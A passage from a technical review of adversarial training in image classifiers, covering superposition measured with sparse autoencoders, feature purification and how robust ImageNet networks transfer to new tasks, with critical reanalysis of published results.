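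The choice of 6.0 and 0.2 makes this close match almost inevitable. The attack limit is 10% of the average input size, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At a sparsity of 0.9, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value of about 5.7. The average input size is then about 9.4 and the limit about 0.94, nearly five times the largest value a weak feature can take. If the network reproduces a weak feature accurately, an attack can add a squared error of about 0.88, whereas ignoring the feature adds at most 0.04. At a sparsity of 0.78, the limit rises to about 1.4, which favors ignoring weak features even more.

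The experiment shows that adversarial training drops features that are much smaller than the attack. The training causes this, because the standard networks kept the same features at the higher sparsity levels. But "non-robust" here only means small. Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature as one whose correlation with a label an attacker can reverse, and the toy model has no labels. A more demanding test would spread the feature sizes evenly between 0.2 and 6.0 and check where the cut-off falls, or make all the features equally large and vary how well they predict a label.

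Elimadi also reports that dropped features interfere more than kept ones, but this result is hard to interpret because the printed formula for interference uses *WW*ᵀ, a 20 × 20 matrix with a row for each hidden unit. Overlaps between features are in *W*ᵀ*W*, which is 100 × 100. As printed, the formula can't give a separate value for each of the 100 features, although the code may have used the right matrix.

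Even with the right table, the comparison has a problem because Elimadi rescales the directions first. A dropped feature's direction is shorter than 0.01, so the rescaled direction may be mostly noise left over from training. Its overlaps with other features would tend to cancel out, giving a total near zero, whereas a kept feature in an opposite pair has a total near −1. Dropped features would then appear to interfere more, even if interference had nothing to do with why the network dropped them.

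### Sparse autoencoders on robust ImageNet networks

Nobody knows the true features of an ImageNet classifier, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a set of directions, usually several times as many as the layer has neurons, and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet-18s from Salman and colleagues' family, with ℓ2 ε values of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Each SAE had eight times as many directions as the layer had neurons and could use 8, 16 or 32 of them for each activation vector. For a given number of directions used, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

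Gorton and Lewis take the lower SAE error on robust networks as a sign that these networks have less superposition. When a layer has more features, an SAE has more to learn, more features tend to be active at once, and closely packed directions are easier to confuse. They write that they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

A steeper spectrum could lower the SAE's error without changing the number of features or their overlaps. Suppose a layer encodes 64 features in perpendicular directions, with no superposition, and all 64 are active on every image. An SAE with one direction for each feature, using 32 at a time, misses half of the variance if the features are equally strong, but only 10% if half of the features have nine times the variance of the others. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which removes differences in overall scale but generally doesn't make two spectra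 equal. The error would also be lower if the same number of features were each active on fewer images.

Adversarial training made the activation spectra of Elimadi's GPT-2 models steeper. SAEs with 12,288 directions, using an average of 32 per token, had a 2.65% lower error on the most robust model than on the standard one. Elimadi treats the steeper spectrum as independent confirmation that adversarial training simplifies the representation. It does confirm this, but it could also explain the lower SAE error without involving superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that untested confounds limit what the ResNet-18 result can show.

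One could check this by generating random activations with the same mean and covariance as each network's and training SAEs on them. If the SAEs still did better on the activations matched to the robust network, the covariance spectrum alone could produce the difference.

Gorton and Lewis found another possible sign of interference by comparing clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 SAE features on average, images altered by single-step attacks activated 128, and images altered by PGD activated 351. We would expect the increase under PGD if strong attacks work by slightly activating many unrelated features. But an SAE may also need more directions to represent any activations that differ a lot from those it was trained on.

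It is also unclear which architecture Gorton and Lewis used. They describe a ResNet-18 but give the widths of its four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. If only the reported widths are wrong, the results stand. If the networks were ResNet-50s, the results would apply to a layer with much less need for superposition, because an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 class directions have to overlap in a layer of 512 neurons but could all be perpendicular in a layer of 2,048.

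### A different count of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used SAEs but reached a different conclusion. They add up how strongly each SAE feature responds over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives feature *i* a share *p<sub>i</sub>*. They then calculate

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)\qquad\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

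*F* is the effective number of features, *N* is the number of neurons, and *ψ* is the measure of superposition. Bi and colleagues apply the same formula for *F* to principal components, but here *F* can exceed *N* because an SAE has more directions than the layer has neurons.

*F* measures how evenly a layer uses its features as well as how many it has. Bereska and colleagues describe it as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, but it can be lower than that. For example, if four independent features have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, *F* is about 2.6, but they need four neurons to avoid overlapping. *F* did track superposition well in toy models with 20 features and five hidden units, where estimates from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights.

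They applied the measure to networks trained with PGD on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised *F* to as much as twice its original value when there were two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. Narrow networks tended to lose effective features, while wide ones tended to gain them.

To test these patterns, Bereska and colleagues calculated a slope for each network. This is the change in *F* per unit of ε, divided by *F* without adversarial training. The table shows how the slope varied with task difficulty and network size.

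| Change in task or network | Effect on the slope | Test |
|---|---|---|
| More classes (2, 3, 5 and 10, counted as equal steps) | −0.745 ± 0.122 per step | z = −6.14, p < 0.001 |
| Larger single-layer network | +0.220 ± 0.037 per unit of log size | z = 5.90, p < 0.001 |
| Wider ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | +31.0 ± 2.0 per unit of log width | t(2) = 15.7, p = 0.004 |

In a ResNet-18 of normal width on CIFAR-10, *F* fell by up to 50% in the earliest layers, stayed about the same in the middle and rose as much as fourfold in the deepest layers. In a network a quarter as wide, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one short of capacity has to drop some features. They call these regimes abundance and scarcity.

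The tests are less conclusive than they look. The ResNet-18 result depends on only four widths. Bereska and colleagues also pooled measurements on clean and attacked images from the same networks. These measurements aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. They can't explain why *F* rose under mild adversarial training in some networks and then fell below its starting point under stronger training, or why fully connected networks gave weaker results than convolutional ones (p of about 0.09, compared with below 0.02). They advise using *F* only to compare networks measured in the same way.

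But the same SAE settings can have different effects on different networks. The SAEs balance squared reconstruction error against a penalty on the total size of the feature values. If a network's activations double, the error term quadruples while the penalty only doubles, so the penalty has half as much influence. In Bereska and colleagues' tests, a weak penalty led SAEs to split one feature into several, and *F* kept rising as the SAE got larger. They used the same penalty for every network and don't mention rescaling the activations. If adversarial training increases activations in the deep layers, it could raise *F* there without adding features.

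The strength of the attacks on CIFAR-10 is uncertain too. Bereska and colleagues list limits (ε) of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the change to each pixel, but their attack takes ten steps of 2/255, so starting from the original image it can change a pixel by at most 20/255, or about 0.08. Either the CIFAR-10 networks had smaller limits than those listed, or the attacks didn't reach the listed limits. The slopes suggest that the limits were smaller. For the double-width ResNet-18 the slope was close to 80, which at ε = 0.3 would mean about 25 times as many effective features. The largest growth they report at normal width is fourfold.

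### Whether both results can be right

The results are compatible if adversarial training reduces the number of features in networks that are short of capacity, as Gorton and Lewis argue, and can increase it in networks with capacity to spare. The toy model has 100 features and 20 hidden units, and an ImageNet ResNet-18 has 1,000 classes and 512 neurons in its last layer, so both seem short of capacity. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has only ten classes to separate, so it has plenty of room to add features.

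This is plausible, but Bereska and colleagues didn't measure any ImageNet networks, and they can't calculate in advance where one regime ends and the other begins. It's also unclear which regime would apply to the ImageNet ResNet-50 in the DR experiments, because its penultimate layer is four times as wide as a ResNet-18's but the task is just as hard.

The two measures could also give conflicting results for the same network. Suppose one layer has 100 equally strong features, with ten active on each image, and another has 200, with five active on each image. An SAE that uses five directions at a time can reconstruct the second layer perfectly but misses half of the first layer's active features. The second layer therefore has less superposition by reconstruction error but twice as much by *F*, assuming both layers have the same number of neurons. SAE error at a fixed sparsity depends mostly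 on how many features each image activates, while *F* depends on how many the layer uses over the whole dataset.

In Elimadi's GPT-2 models, SAE error and a count of features over many inputs changed in the same direction. On sentences where the model must work out which of two people a pronoun-like gap refers to, the robust model had 1,196 SAE features active at the relevant words, 26% fewer than the standard model's 1,612. For image classifiers, the obvious next step is to apply both measures to the same pairs of networks, starting with Salman and colleagues' public ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s.

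Shi and colleagues seem right to conclude, more narrowly, that controlled experiments show overlapping features can make a network vulnerable, but that it is still unknown how often this happens in ordinary deep networks.

### Feature purification

Adversarial training might also make a network robust without changing the number of features at all. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved that this happens in a two-layer ReLU network on a particular kind of data. Each input is a sum of a few features, out of *d* possible ones with perpendicular directions, plus noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the feature values. After standard training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form:

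$$w\approx M_j+c\,\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j}w^{\star}_{j'}M_{j'}$$

Here *M<sub>j</sub>* is the direction of the feature that the neuron has learned to detect, *k* is the typical number of active features, *w*\* holds the weight of each feature in the label, and *c* is a constant. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture because it contains a little of every other feature. Gradient descent keeps adding a little of this mixture to each neuron because its direction correlates with the label on average.

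For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, 25 of which are active at a time with values of ±0.2, and that *c* and the size of every label weight are 1. Each input then has a size of 1, and the mixture contains 0.0025 of each feature. On an ordinary input, the 25 active features mostly cancel out, so the mixture changes the neuron's response by about 0.0025. If an attacker changes all 10,000 features by 0.001, each in the direction of its label weight, the mixture changes the response by 0.025. The attack is a tenth of the size of the input but has ten times the effect through the mixture, and it affects all such neurons at once.

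Standard training therefore produces a network that is accurate on clean inputs but has almost no robust accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that further adversarial training makes it almost perfectly robust while changing the weights by a fraction that shrinks to zero as *d* grows. This further training removes the mixtures but keeps the features. The standard-trained network is also a clear case of vulnerability without superposition, since the features are perpendicular and the network has more neurons than features.

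Allen-Zhu and Li compared the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-34 before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For most neurons, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights was at least about 0.8, compared with below about 0.2 between different neurons in the same network. Adversarial training raised the ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%. These results fit the theory, although a cosine similarity of 0.8 means that 36% of the new weights' squared length is perpendicular to the old weights. Starting from a standard network also makes small changes more likely, whereas Salman and colleagues trained their robust networks from scratch.

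Elimadi's toy results, in which 70 of 100 features disappear, seem to contradict purification mainly because the attacks are larger. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem covers attacks smaller than the smallest non-zero value of any feature, so the network can resist them and still detect every feature. Elimadi's attacks are several times larger than the weak features. A real image classifier probably has some features weaker than the attack and some stronger, so adversarial training could remove the weak ones and clean up the strong ones.

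Purification alone probably can't explain why robust networks have higher DR. The mixtures barely respond to ordinary images, so removing them would hardly change the activations a linear probe learns from.

### Feature count and redundancy

A drop in the number of features could raise DR, because it leaves room to store each remaining feature in more neurons. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced *F* by up to 50% in small networks trained on a logic task, with the strongest effect in narrow networks. They suggest that the same trade-off explains this, because dropout forces a network to copy each feature into several neurons, so fewer features fit. But they didn't measure the copies, and accuracy fell as well, so *F* may have dropped because the networks learned less. In the ResNet-50s that Nanda and colleagues trained, dropout had almost no effect on DR.

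How many features a layer encodes and how redundantly it encodes them can change independently. If each feature has its own neuron and adversarial training silences half of the neurons, the layer encodes half as many features, but a random 10% of its neurons still recovers only about a tenth of the remaining features. Redundancy can also rise while the number of features stays the same, for instance if 50 features that were each encoded by a single neuron become spread across the whole layer.

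Superposition and redundancy can occur together. In the toy model, most features involve many of the 20 hidden units. Removing ten random units leaves ten that still carry some trace of nearly every feature, but it raises the typical overlap from about 0.2 to about 0.3. A probe for one feature would get noisier but would not fail completely. A layer can therefore have a high DR on an easy task while encoding far more features than it has neurons.

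## How adversarially trained models perform on new tasks

The number of features in a layer doesn't predict how well the layer will transfer, because a new task needs only some of them. The direct test is to reuse standard and robust networks on new tasks and compare the results. In the 2020 comparison by Salman and colleagues, how much better the robust networks did depended heavily on the dataset and on ε. Resistance to attacks on the new task has to be measured separately, and the results differ from those for transfer.

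### The 2020 comparison

Salman and colleagues used 12 datasets, with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. For each dataset, they used one set of random seeds to choose among their four ResNet architectures and, for robust models, to choose ε as well. They then measured accuracy over ten runs with different seeds. The table orders the datasets by how much robust features helped in fixed-feature transfer.

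| Dataset | Fixed-feature, standard | Fixed-feature, robust | Full-network, standard | Full-network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| Cars (196 models) | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft (100 variants) | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food (101 dishes) | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
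| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Birdsnap (500 bird species) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |

In fixed-feature transfer, the robust score is higher on every dataset, by 5.2 points on average. But more than half of the total gain comes from the two CIFAR datasets, and on Flowers, Pets and DTD the gain is under a quarter of a point. Retraining the whole network shrinks the average gain to about 0.8 points. (The features weren't completely fixed. Salman and colleagues froze the weights but let the averages used by the network's normalisation layers adapt to the new dataset.)

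The advantage also appears with ℓ∞ training. ResNet-50s trained at ℓ∞ limits between 0.5/255 and 8/255 had fixed-feature accuracies of 90.55% to 93.68% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.16% for the standard network. Robust networks transferred better than networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so learning to ignore texture doesn't seem to be enough to produce the gain.

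Salman and colleagues also tested object detection (drawing a box around each object) and instance segmentation (marking each object's pixels). They took ResNet-50s trained at different values of ε and retrained them on two standard datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO. Starting from the best robust network gave better results than starting from the standard one on every task. The advantage over the best available standard network is less clear. A slightly different standard ResNet-50, the one the software's default settings were tuned for, scored 0.07 points higher than the best robust network on COCO detection.

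### Choosing or fixing ε

The table above is hard to interpret because the search covered architectures as well as ε, and the best robust and best standard networks often have different architectures. Salman and colleagues also published fixed-feature scores for every network, so we can compare robust and standard networks with the same architecture. These are the scores for ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Standard | Best robust score (its ε) | ε = 3 |
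|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 79.43% (3) | 79.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% (3) | 94.77% |
| Cars | 44.52% | 47.28% (0.5) | 40.34% |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 41.83% (1) | 39.32% |
| Food | 65.49% | 65.95% (0.05) | 58.90% |
| SUN397 | 54.69% | 54.82% (0.01) | 49.30% |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95% | 91.07% (1) | 87.43% |
| Birdsnap | 48.35% | 49.19% (0.1) | 37.10% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21% | 82.51% (0.05) | 75.42% |
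| Flowers | 91.28% | 91.26% (0.1) | 86.49% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 91.27% (0.03) | 82.54% |
| DTD | 68.14% | 70.21% (0.01) | 59.59% |

At ε = 3, the robust ResNet-50 does better than the standard one on only three of the 12 datasets, and on Birdsnap it does 11 points worse. If one picks ε separately for each dataset, the robust network almost never does worse, partly because the options include ε = 0.01, which produces a practically standard network. The search supports the claim that some amount of adversarial training often helps, but not the stronger claim that highly robust networks are better feature extractors in general.

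Terzi, Maggipinto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, fixed ε in advance and got mixed results, as one would expect. Linear probes on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet at ε = 3 were more accurate than probes on a standard ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100 (77.94% against 64.48%), handwritten digits (98.03% against 93.91%) and pictures of clothing (90.09% against 86.38%). They were less accurate for aircraft (33.81% against 36.72%), indoor scenes (63.06% against 72.84%), birds, cars, dogs and flowers.

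Terzi and colleagues also pre-trained networks on the CIFAR datasets, at ε = 1. When transferred from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the robust network reached 44.92% accuracy, compared with 35.76% for the standard one. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the robust network was less accurate, at 74.47% compared with 80.18%. They attribute this pattern to how far the new task is from the old one.

On Aircraft, with the same architecture and the same ε, Salman and colleagues found a gain of 2 points from adversarial training, while Terzi and colleagues found a loss of 3. The standard networks' CIFAR-100 scores also differ by more than 6 points between the two studies. A difference of two or three points may therefore come from how each group trained the probe or from the particular pre-trained network, so it is weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training.

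Searching over ε also favours robust models because it picks the best of nine ℓ2-robust versions of each architecture, while there is only one standard version. If the nine were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would still score about 1.5 points above their average. Repeating the transfer runs with new seeds doesn't remove this advantage, because the runs reuse the same pre-trained networks, along with any chance differences between them. In the ResNet-50 table, half of the gains are under 1 point. The gains on the CIFAR datasets are far too large to be luck, and those on Aircraft and Cars probably aren't luck either, but the rest are hard to tell from noise.

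### ImageNet accuracy and network width

Salman and colleagues suggest that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help transfer, and that raising ε increases robustness but reduces accuracy. If so, more accurate networks should transfer better among those trained with the same ε.

They tested this with full-network transfer from six other architectures, all trained at ε = 3. The least accurate on ImageNet (41.03%) reached 95.99% on CIFAR-10, and the most accurate (66.12%) reached 98.67%. A straight line relating the two accuracies explained 97% of the variation between architectures, compared with 79% for the standard versions. But the line fitted the robust networks better than the standard ones on only three of the seven datasets they report. On Flowers it explained just 38% for the robust networks, mainly because one small network scored 26.98%, which looks like a failed training run,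 while the other five scored above 91%.

Comparing models with similar ImageNet accuracy gives more direct evidence that robustness matters too. The WRN-50-4 at ε = 1 nearly matches the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In fixed-feature transfer, it does better on eight of the 12 datasets, by 21 points on CIFAR-100 and 6 on Aircraft, and is never more than 2.5 points worse. Its greater width might account for some of the gain. However, a ResNet-50 at ε = 0.25 also scores 13 points higher than the standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with a drop of less than 2 points on ImageNet.

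Salman and colleagues also report that robust networks keep improving with width while standard ones level off or get worse. Their fixed-feature scores on CIFAR-100 fit this description:

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 | WRN-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 54.58% | 57.94% | 60.14% | 57.68% |
| ε = 0.01 | 53.92% | 60.06% | 59.52% | 72.88% |
| ε = 3 | 73.91% | 79.43% | 80.61% | 81.08% |

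The second row casts doubt on the claim about standard networks. Raising ε from 0 to 0.01 increases the widest network's score by 15 points and hardly affects the other three. Spread evenly over an image, an ℓ2 change of 0.01 alters each value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level. Training against such tiny changes seems unlikely to help one architecture so much and barely affect the others. More likely, the standard WRN-50-4 transfers unusually poorly because of bad luck or some unrecorded difference in its training. At ε = 0.01, the WRN-50-4 beats the WRN-50-2 on all 12 datasets, so networks with almost no adversarial training may also keep improving with width.

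This also affects the main result, because the WRN-50-4 has the highest robust score on all 12 datasets. If we replace its standard version with the ε = 0.01 version, choosing a larger ε adds 8 points on CIFAR-100, 6 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Cars, but less than 1 point on each of the other nine. So the evidence for a large advantage comes mostly from the CIFAR datasets. Training a second standard WRN-50-4 from a different random start would be an easy way to check.

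### Whether robustness carries over

A robust network reused on a new task may or may not resist attacks there, whatever its clean accuracy. With fixed-feature transfer, there is a simple reason to expect some resistance. A linear probe gives class *i* the score *a<sub>i</sub>*·*z* + *b<sub>i</sub>*, where *z* is the list of penultimate activations, *a<sub>i</sub>* is a list of weights and *b<sub>i</sub>* is an offset. If an attack changes the activations by Δ*z*, the gap between the scores of two classes changes by

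$$\left|(a_i-a_j)\cdot\Delta z\right|\;\le\;\|a_i-a_j\|\,\|\Delta z\|$$

For example, suppose an attack can move a robust network's activations by at most 0.5, and the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 2. The attack can then change the gap between the two classes' scores by at most 1, so if an image's correct class leads by 1.5, the attack can't switch the prediction to the other class. In a standard network, the same attack might move the activations by 5, which could change the gap by 10.

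Terzi and colleagues proved a version of this using Fisher information, which here measures how sensitive an output is to small changes in the image:

$$\operatorname{tr}F_{y|x}\;\le\;\operatorname{tr}F_{z|x}$$

The left side is the total sensitivity of the probe's output *y* to the image *x*, and the right side is that of the activations. A linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't add sensitivity in this sense. But robustness on the new task also depends on how well the features separate its classes, so Terzi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that every model built on robust features has to be robust. If two breeds of dog produce activations only 0.3 apart, and an attack can move them by 0.5, no linear boundary between the breeds will be robust.

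Vulnerability to attack tends to carry over to a linear probe. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ResNets with several kinds of pre-training and found that their vulnerability on ImageNet closely matched their vulnerability after linear probing. For MoCoV3, an attack lowered accuracy by 54% on ImageNet and by 56% after probing.

Full-network transfer removes this protection. Ordinary training on the new task doesn't penalise non-robust features, so the network can learn them again. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) lists three networks that had adversarial pre-training without labels and then ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy was 79% to 87% on clean images, but 3% to 18% under a 20-step PGD attack.

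Yagoda and colleagues propose training a small classifier on frozen features from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. Without adversarial training, one such linear classifier kept 49% accuracy under the same PGD attack but only 5% under AutoAttack. Some of their other classifiers scored higher under AutoAttack than under APGD, which shouldn't normally happen because AutoAttack includes APGD, a variant of PGD. The random noise the method adds to each image may be the cause. These figures are therefore poor evidence of robustness.

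Resistance to ordinary image damage, such as noise and blur, follows a similar pattern. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) reused ResNet-50s that data augmentation had made resistant to such damage. With the reused weights frozen, noise lowered object detection scores by 16% for one of these networks and by 36% for a standard one. After full retraining on CIFAR-10, the standard network was the most resistant.

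Yamada and Otani also retrained four of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s for detection and for labelling every pixel in an image. Networks with a higher ε were less accurate on clean images but lost a smaller share of their accuracy on damaged ones. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training doesn't help robustness transfer, because the network at ε = 0.1 was the most resistant on ImageNet but the least resistant on the new tasks. The result could equally mean that some benefit of a high ε remained after retraining, although clean accuracy was lower.

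Robustness can also carry over to new tasks when a model adapts without changing its weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that learns a new task from labelled examples in its input. After adversarial pre-training on a family of simple classification tasks, a deep enough model approaches the best possible robust accuracy on unseen tasks from that family, even if the examples are clean. But it needs more examples than ordinary prediction does, and adversarial pre-training can lower its accuracy on clean inputs however much data it gets.

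### Adversarial fine-tuning

High robust accuracy on a new task usually requires further adversarial training on that task, called adversarial or robust fine-tuning, which is slow. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) trained a robust Swin transformer on Caltech-256 for 40 passes through the data. Ordinary full-network transfer took 2.3 hours, and adversarial fine-tuning took 13.5. Freezing everything except the probe cut the ordinary time to 0.7 hours but the adversarial time only to 12, because most of the computation in adversarial training goes into finding the attacks.

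Zhao and Bagchi found that using a single-step attack cut training time by about three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.4 points on average, depending on ε. Training a network from scratch with single-step attacks can leave it with almost no resistance to stronger attacks. Starting from a robust network seems to prevent this at the usual values of ε.

The results also favour keeping a robust network's weights frozen. At an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255, an adversarially trained probe on frozen features reached 86.74% clean and 52.21% robust accuracy, compared with 77.87% and 50.13% after retraining all the weights. Adding small trainable layers to the frozen network gave the highest clean and robust accuracy, at 86.92% and 56.86%.

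Most publicly available networks aren't robust, so it matters whether adversarial fine-tuning can start from a standard one. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that this often fails with the usual method, which keeps the perturbation limit ε constant. With ε at 4/255, a standard Swin transformer didn't begin to learn the Aircraft dataset until after the 30th of 50 passes through the data. They proposed a schedule that trains on clean images for the first 12 passes, raises ε steadily until the 37th, and then holds it constant. The table shows the schedule's effect on standard and robust versions of the convolutional network ConvNeXt.

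| Starting network and dataset | Constant ε, clean | Constant ε, robust | Schedule, clean | Schedule, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Aircraft | 7.6% | 4.5% | 78.4% | 38.0% |
| Robust, Aircraft | 78.3% | 62.0% | 80.2% | 49.7% |
| Standard, Caltech-256 | 83.3% | 61.5% | 89.4% | 61.5% |
| Robust, Caltech-256 | 85.2% | 67.1% | 87.9% | 66.9% |

With the schedule, the standard network's clean accuracy is close to the robust network's on Aircraft and slightly higher on Caltech-256. But its robust accuracy is 24 points lower on Aircraft and 6 points lower on Caltech-256 when each network uses the method that gives it the highest robust accuracy. Adversarial pre-training therefore improves robustness a great deal on a hard task, even when it doesn't improve clean accuracy.

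Robust pre-training did less well in a larger benchmark. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pre-trained networks, five of them robust, on six small datasets. It combined each network with two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning and tuned the training settings separately for each combination. The tests covered clean images, common image damage and attacks in three norms. Robust networks took the top three places when the pre-trained network was frozen or fully retrained for only five passes over the data, but the best of them came ninth when full retraining lasted 50 passes.

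However, the frozen networks performed poorly in absolute terms. The top-ranked one averaged about 30% accuracy across all datasets and tests, compared with 66% for the best network after 50 passes of full retraining. So robust pre-training helps most when little retraining is possible, which is also when accuracy is lowest.

Three versions of ConvNeXt-Base in the benchmark help separate the effects of adversarial pre-training and pre-training data. After 50 passes with the better kind of fine-tuning, the standard version pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 54.7% and the robust version 55.4%. A standard version pre-trained on a much larger ImageNet with about 22,000 classes averaged 66.0%, so more data added about 11 points here, while adversarial pre-training added less than 1. These averages mix clean and robust accuracy, and the benchmark's training settings were chosen more carefully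 than in most studies, which may be why the benefit of robust pre-training is smaller than the results of Ngnawé and colleagues would suggest.

Adversarial fine-tuning of a standard network can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier method that raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The paper's alternative combines two adversarially fine-tuned networks with a third trained only on clean images, and relies on whichever is more confident about each image. This kept clean accuracy high and often improved it, though the third network learns from the new task's data and may account for much of the improvement. The paper also considers a weaker attacker, who knows the public pre-trained network but not the finished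 classifier.

### Comparison with current pre-trained networks

It is unclear whether the clean-accuracy advantage that Salman and colleagues found would hold against today's large pre-trained networks. Many of these are transformers or modern convolutional networks trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. The recent benchmarks don't settle this because they use adversarial fine-tuning, while the advantage was found with ordinary training on the new task. A fair test would repeat the 12-dataset comparison with standard and robust versions of a current architecture, pre-trained on the same data.

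The indirect evidence is mixed. The ConvNeXt results suggest that extra pre-training data can help much more than adversarial pre-training, at least when fine-tuning is adversarial. But on CIFAR-10, the best robust network from 2020 reached 98.70% clean accuracy with full retraining, while Yagoda and colleagues report 97.88% for a standard ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pre-trained on about 21,000 ImageNet classes. The two networks were fine-tuned differently, so the comparison can't show which pre-training is better, but it shows that the older robust networks are still competitive on the kind of dataset that suits them best.

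## Whether the spread of information explains the transfer results

The published numbers are mostly evidence against redundancy as the cause of better transfer, though the two sometimes increase together. Adversarial training raises DR, and with a well-chosen ε it often improves transfer. Nanda and colleagues also found higher DR in vision transformers pre-trained on a larger ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, than in the same architectures pre-trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and more pre-training data usually helps transfer too. But adversarial training and extra data each change many things about a network at once, so these results don't show that redundancy causes the improvement.

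### Rotating the layer

Spreading information over more neurons can't by itself improve a linear probe that uses the whole layer. Suppose someone rotates the activations *z*, replacing the 2,048 neurons with 2,048 perpendicular combinations of them. If *R* is the rotation and *a* is a probe's list of weights for one class, then

$$a^{\top}z=(Ra)^{\top}(Rz)\qquad\qquad \|Ra\|=\|a\|$$

For every probe on the original neurons, there is therefore a probe on the rotated ones that gives every image the same scores and has weights of the same overall size. Training with the usual penalty on squared weights should work equally well on both sets of neurons.

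However, rotating the layer can change DR a great deal without changing the accuracy of a full-layer probe. DR is low if the rotation makes each neuron represent one principal component, and high if it spreads every component over the whole layer.

DR also depends on how many directions hold most of the variance, and rotation can't change that number. So a better version of the argument is that robust networks transfer better because they use fewer directions. This is possible in principle, since a probe with fewer strong directions to fit might overfit less.

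### Comparing redundancy with transfer

Nanda and colleagues measured DR on robust networks that Salman and colleagues had already tested for transfer, so we can compare the two sets of results. Neither group made this comparison, so the conclusion is an inference across two studies. The table gives the change in fixed-feature accuracy, in percentage points, from ε = 0 to ε = 3 for the three ResNets and four datasets that appear in both.

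| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +15.68 | +19.33 | −7.08 | −13.26 |
| ResNet-50 | +15.16 | +21.49 | −4.79 | −8.38 |
| WRN-50-2 | +13.81 | +20.47 | −5.17 | −7.30 |

The robust ResNet-50 had higher DR on all four datasets but transferred better on only two. The pattern is the same for the WRN-50-2, whose standard and robust versions share a training recipe.

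Overfitting doesn't explain the pattern either. Flowers has 20 training images per class and Pets about 100, compared with 500 for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. If using fewer directions helped by reducing overfitting, we would expect the largest gains on Flowers and Pets, but accuracy falls on both.

DR's relative threshold favours the less accurate network, which may partly explain the robust network's higher DR on Flowers and Pets. But the robust ResNet-50 also had higher CKA between part of the layer and the whole layer, on images from every dataset.

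The ε values in the two studies don't match well either. Salman and colleagues report that the best ε for transfer tends to be about ten times smaller for other datasets than for the CIFAR datasets. Nanda and colleagues measured DR only at an ℓ2 ε of 3 and an ℓ∞ ε of 4/255, so nobody knows whether the networks that transfer best to most datasets are unusually redundant.

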